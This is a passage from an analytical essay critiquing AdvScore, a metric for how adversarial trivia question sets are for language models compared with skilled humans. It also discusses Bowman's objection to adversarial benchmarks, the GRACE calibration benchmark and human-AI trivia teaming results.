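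The nine questions in the table show the same tendency. From highest to lowest δ, κ also falls at every step except at the question about the Eminem song. Sung says that the painting question scores low because of its high δ, pointing out that the sky in the picture has several colors. But removing the penalty would raise its score only from 0.188 to 0.208. Although Sung singles it out as ambiguous, it already has the highest score of the four AdvQA questions.

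According to a footnote, the filter for highly skilled people applies to crowdworkers, and the researchers use the responses of hand-picked experts, such as trivia players, directly. This may only mean that no expert was filtered out, because the printed δ values look much more like spreads of predicted chances than spreads of the experts' actual right and wrong answers. Three of the AdvQA questions have a human success rate of one third. If δ were calculated from the actual answers, it would not depend on γ, and it would be 0.44 for all three questions, the average distance from the mean when a third of the answers are right. The printed values are 0.102, 0.051 and 0.034.

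A low γ also shrinks the margin, so ambiguous questions do not necessarily get high scores. With γ = 0.1, the question of difficulty 0.5 in the worked example would score about 0.03 instead of 0.82. AdvScore therefore marks down questions that behave like coin tosses through the margin and the bonus. The penalty adds little and falls mostly on questions that discriminate well.

### The two earlier formulas

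In the January 2024 preprint, Sung and colleagues scored whole sets of questions to reward their writers. They used the same three letters, μ, κ and δ, for different quantities. They estimated each question's difficulty separately for people and for machines, and the margin μ was the average absolute gap between the two. κ was the average discriminability. δ measured how much the questions varied in difficulty for people, and a higher value was better because they wanted a mixture of easier and harder questions. They standardised each quantity to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, averaged the three, and multiplied that average by the number of questions in the set.

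With separate difficulties, a question could be harder for machines or harder for people, but the absolute gap didn't show which. The preprint's examples include a question about islands named by a German admiral, which was hard only for machines, and one about the theme of an early Adidas Yeezy shoe, which was hard only for people. If the gaps were the same size, both questions would have added equally to a writer's margin, although the shoe question is the opposite of adversarial.

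The rest of the formula also had problems. It added the three parts, so high discriminability could make up for a small margin. Because of the standardising, a score only compared a writer with others in the same contest, so nobody could use it to track a dataset over several years. A below-average set could have a negative score, so its writer could lose points by adding more questions of the same quality.

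A draft from June 2024 restored the direction by subtracting the best model's chance of answering correctly from the best human's, using separate parameters for people and machines. A question's score could then be positive or negative regardless of the rest of the dataset. But some of the estimates were extreme, which is a common problem when there are few answers to fit. For example, if no model answers a question correctly, the models' results put no upper limit on how difficult it is for them, so only the assumptions built into the fit limit the estimate. Relying on one person and one model also made the result sensitive to a single unusual contestant.

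The 2025 version avoids most of this by fitting people and models together and comparing averages over skilled groups. Each question's difficulty is now estimated from all the answers, and people and models are on one scale. Multiplication keeps the sign of the margin and prevents high discriminability from making up for a missing margin. But Sung and colleagues gave up the separate difficulties for people and machines, which could show that a question was hard for machines in particular. The effect is visible in the question about the German admiral, which had the largest gap of all the questions that were hard only for machines in the January 2024 preprint. Under the published formula it scores 0.051, the lowest of the four AdvQA questions in the table, although different answerers may account for part of the change.

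## What AdvScore found, and how far the findings hold

The published AdvScore results cover four datasets, three of which Boyd-Graber helped to create:

- AdvQA, the 182 trivia questions from the 2023 writing competition
- TrickMe, the quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can*
- FM2 ("Fool Me Twice"), true-or-false claims based on Wikipedia
- Bamboogle, the only outside set, whose short questions each combine two facts

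Ten models answered the questions. The oldest was DPR, the retrieval system from 2020. The others were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a Mistral model, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Command R+. Sung reports these averages:

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
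| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

On AdvQA, a skilled person's predicted chance of answering correctly was on average 17 percentage points higher than a skilled model's. On Bamboogle it was 12 points lower. (Sung's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, but that would produce a score of about 0.20. The 0.09 in the table fits the printed score.)

AdvQA's lead over TrickMe may come more from discriminability than from a wider skill gap. Its κ of 0.93 corresponds to a γ of about 2.7, compared with 0.8 for TrickMe, and a high γ increases both the margin and the bonus. If every question had its dataset's typical γ and a difficulty halfway between the two groups' skill levels, a skill gap of 0.26 would produce AdvQA's margin, while TrickMe's smaller margin would require a gap of 0.44.

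### Who answered

In this version of IRT, whether a dataset scores positive or negative depends only on whether its skilled people are more skilled on average than its skilled models, so the choice of people matters a great deal. Teams of three or four trivia experts gave some of AdvQA's answers, while crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

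An earlier draft, *ADVSCORE*, offers a partial check. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) scored AdvQA twice, once with answers from the live teams and once with written answers from crowdworkers. They used the older formula, which compared the best human with the best of three models (GPT-4, a small Llama 2 and DPR).

| Dataset | June 2024 draft | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.34 (live teams), 0.31 (crowdworkers) | 0.31 |
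| TrickMe | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.03 | −0.21 |

AdvQA scored much higher than the other datasets with either group, so the expert teams are unlikely to explain its whole lead. But κ was 0.82 with the teams and only 0.48 with the crowdworkers. Sung and colleagues attribute the lower value to the crowdworkers having similar levels of skill. κ is meant to describe the questions, but it depended heavily on who answered them. The draft's estimates were also unstable. For example, one FM2 claim had a difficulty for humans of 12,908.

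AdvQA ranked first and Bamboogle last in both versions, but TrickMe and FM2 swapped places and their scores changed sign. Both draft scores were close to zero, so a small change was enough to flip them. The formula and the models both changed between versions, so it is impossible to tell which was responsible. Either way, AdvQA's first place is much better supported than the finding that TrickMe is adversarial and FM2 is not.

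The counts of human answers don't agree either. The draft gives 9,347 for all four datasets, while Sung gives 10,391 for Bamboogle alone. The researchers may have collected more in between, though the number of people recruited online stayed at 165. These people are "trivia experts" in the draft but crowdworkers in the dissertation, and the difference is substantial because the metric compares models with skilled humans. For AdvQA, Sung counts 172 people including the 165 crowdworkers, which leaves seven others, too few for even one person from each of the eight expert teams.

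### The scores from 2020 to 2024

Sung also calculated a score for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they appeared. TrickMe started as the most adversarial of the four datasets, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onwards. AdvQA's score declined least and finished highest. Sung suggests that Bamboogle's score fell because its questions are simple and all rely on the same two-step trick. For FM2, Sung suggests that models either got better at checking facts like those in the dataset or saw similar material in training.

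The years refer to the models, not the questions. AdvQA's score for 2020, for example, shows how a 2020 system did on questions from 2023.

The year 2020 is a poor starting point because DPR is the only model listed for it. The published formula averages the models whose skill is above the mean, and a single model cannot be above its own mean, so Sung must have treated 2020 differently. DPR is also a search system, and the AdvQA writers had revised their questions against it. Most of the TrickMe questions targeted an older retrieval system. Much of the fall after 2020 may therefore come from the switch from search systems to language models rather than from steady improvement in one kind of model.

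Sung's list for 2024 includes Llama 2 again but not GPT-4, so it is unclear whether each year's score used all the models to date or only those listed for that year. Either way, the score reflects an average over the better models, so a dataset could keep a positive score after the best model had overtaken people.

This may have happened with TrickMe. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 answered 80% of TrickMe's questions correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues. They call the questions "insufficiently adversarial", although TrickMe's published AdvScore is positive.

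The newest models in the series date from 2024, so AdvQA's first place does not show that skilled people would still beat current models on it.

### Which questions defeated the models

To find out what made AdvQA hard for models, Sung and colleagues labelled each question with one tactic and one topic, then used logistic regression, a method for relating features to a yes-or-no outcome, to see which labels went with a high AdvScore. Commonsense knowledge stood out among the tactics and lifestyle among the topics. Sung and colleagues conclude that models still struggled with common sense.

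But only eight questions had the commonsense label and eleven the lifestyle label, so one or two unusual questions could have changed the result. Most questions used other tactics, including 57 that combined familiar clues and 50 that needed several steps of reasoning. It is also unclear what the yes-or-no outcome was, since every question in AdvQA has a positive score.

Sung and colleagues' main example asks which play you get by subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges in the United States, and seven minus four gives Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Answering the question seems to require general knowledge and subtraction more than common sense, and the label "logic and calculation" would fit at least as well. They describe the question's score of 0.27 as notably high, but it is below AdvQA's average of 0.31.

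The June 2024 draft had identified different weaknesses: questions that depend on a particular date or event, and the topic of television and film. Only five questions are labeled as depending on a date or event. The published version states that AdvQA has few questions on television and film, and treats this as a sign that the dataset does not depend on recent news. But with 22 questions, television and film is the third largest of the ten topics.

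A larger sample would not fully solve this, because AdvScore cannot isolate questions that are hard specifically for models. Comparing the success rates of people and models for each tactic would be a more direct test.

### Bowman's objection

In a slide talk from about 2022, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Sam Bowman objects to test sets built entirely from examples that a particular system got wrong. He accepts that such examples may be useful for training models, studying their behavior, and comparing the robustness of a known group of models, but he considers them "unfixably broken" as benchmarks.

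One of his reasons is that a model's rank depends partly on how closely it resembles the system the writers worked against. That system scores zero by design, and similar systems also score low. AdvScore does not remove this effect. DPR was both a target for the AdvQA writers and one of the ten models scored, and IRT counts its many wrong answers as evidence of low skill. The problem is smaller for GPT-4 and the Llama models, which gave the writers no live feedback.

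Bowman also argues that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless, because anybody could build a test on which humans score zero the same way, by keeping only questions that humans get wrong. AdvScore reduces this problem by using human answers, since a question that everyone gets wrong adds almost nothing to the score. But the selection still favors people. The AdvQA writers looked for questions that machines would miss, and editors and players removed those that seemed unfair to humans. A positive score therefore shows that writers could find questions on which people did better than models, not that people were better at trivia in general.

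AdvScore does not address Bowman's remaining point, that a harder test is not necessarily more representative. Selecting questions because a model fails them can move the test away from the task it was supposed to measure. Bowman recommends deciding what to test, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample and checking every item thoroughly, even if the test ends up small. AdvQA is small and thoroughly checked, but nobody chose its questions to represent any wider set. A second set of questions, written by the same people without feedback from models, would have been a useful comparison.

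Bowman also worries about "underclaiming", by which he means using results from such tests to suggest that AI is less capable than it is. Repeating the measurement as models change, as Sung did, is a sensible precaution, because a reader who knew only TrickMe's 2020 score would have badly underestimated the models of 2024.

### Confidence and the GRACE benchmark

Sung and colleagues acknowledge that AdvScore depends on expensive human experts, and suggest using models to select promising questions so that people have fewer to judge. They also point out that AdvScore does not account for a model's confidence, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence counts the same as one given with low confidence.

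The GRACE benchmark, which several of the same researchers presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, deals with confidence directly. It contains 243 pyramidal quizbowl questions, each at least five sentences long. Writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence, and tried to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and a small Mistral model) then played 93 matches. A correct answer earned ten points and an early wrong answer lost five, so contestants had to judge when they had enough information to buzz.

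Sung and colleagues score a model's confidence with a metric called CalScore. Each clue contributes

(1 − h) × g × c,

where c is the model's confidence, g is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and h is the share of human buzzes up to that point that were correct. Suppose a model is wrong with 90% confidence. If no human team has yet answered correctly, the clue contributes −0.9. If 80% of the human buzzes so far were correct, it contributes only −0.18, on the reasoning that people are then more likely to notice the mistake. CalScore averages these contributions and rescales them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. GPT-4 scored 0.588 and the Mistral model 0.881 when the models stated their own confidence.

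The main result is that people were generally less accurate than the best models but better at judging when they were right. In a separate survey of fifteen players, people who had the right answer were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, compared with less than 45% for the models. The models were also more likely than people to buzz when they were wrong. One question about Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly named Walker.

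Bowman's objection also applies to this result. The instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses from GPT-3.5, so the questions were partly selected to make a closely related model look overconfident. The researchers had also used ordinary questions to set the models' threshold for buzzing. GRACE is good evidence that models can be badly overconfident on questions like these, but it probably overstates how much worse than people they generally are.

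### Humans and machines in 2026

By May 20, 2026, when Carroll published the University of Maryland feature, Boyd-Graber thought that "the computer is now better at answering questions than humans", including humans who are good at it. The feature gives figures of 70% for the computer and about 55% for people, but Carroll does not identify the questions used, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the AdvQA results.

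*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for questions written with an adversarial method. In two tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose their AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each part of a bonus question, the humans answered first, then saw two AI teammates' answers and made a final decision.

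| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 42.8% |
| One AI teammate, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI teammates | 77.6% |
| Humans or at least one AI teammate | 81.2% |
| Final team answer | 81.7% |

The third and fourth rows imply that the humans had a correct answer that both AI teammates lacked only 3.6% of the time. This is a demanding test, because the AI side had two attempts and the teams had chosen their AI teammates. The writers also wanted questions that drew on the strengths of both sides, rather than questions only people could answer. Still, if AdvScore were calculated for this set, it would probably be negative.

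The humans mostly contributed good judgement about which answer to trust. They kept 98% of their own correct answers, and in 5.5% of cases the team reached the right answer when neither the humans nor the AI teammates had started with it. The final answers were therefore slightly more accurate than the best of all the initial ones.

People may still be well ahead when the clues are sounds. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026), with Boyd-Graber as senior author, collects 9,690 audio questions, many about music, films and voices. It cites the AdvScore paper and uses IRT, but reports accuracy and estimated skill instead of an AdvScore. People answered 32% of the questions correctly without answer options, while 18 models averaged 9% and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 17%. Most of the questions come from existing trivia collections and were not selected because a model had failed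 on them, so Bowman's objection has less force here.

The comparison also has weaknesses. Kabir and colleagues collected only 1,517 human answers, fewer than one for every six questions, and participants could concentrate on categories they knew well. When the models were given four options, they averaged 16%, although random guessing would give 25%. With the options but no audio, they scored 1.3%. Kabir and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to a preference for plausible wrong options. But a score as low as 1.3% suggests that the models often did not choose an option or gave answers in an unusable form, which may also have lowered their scores when they had the audio.
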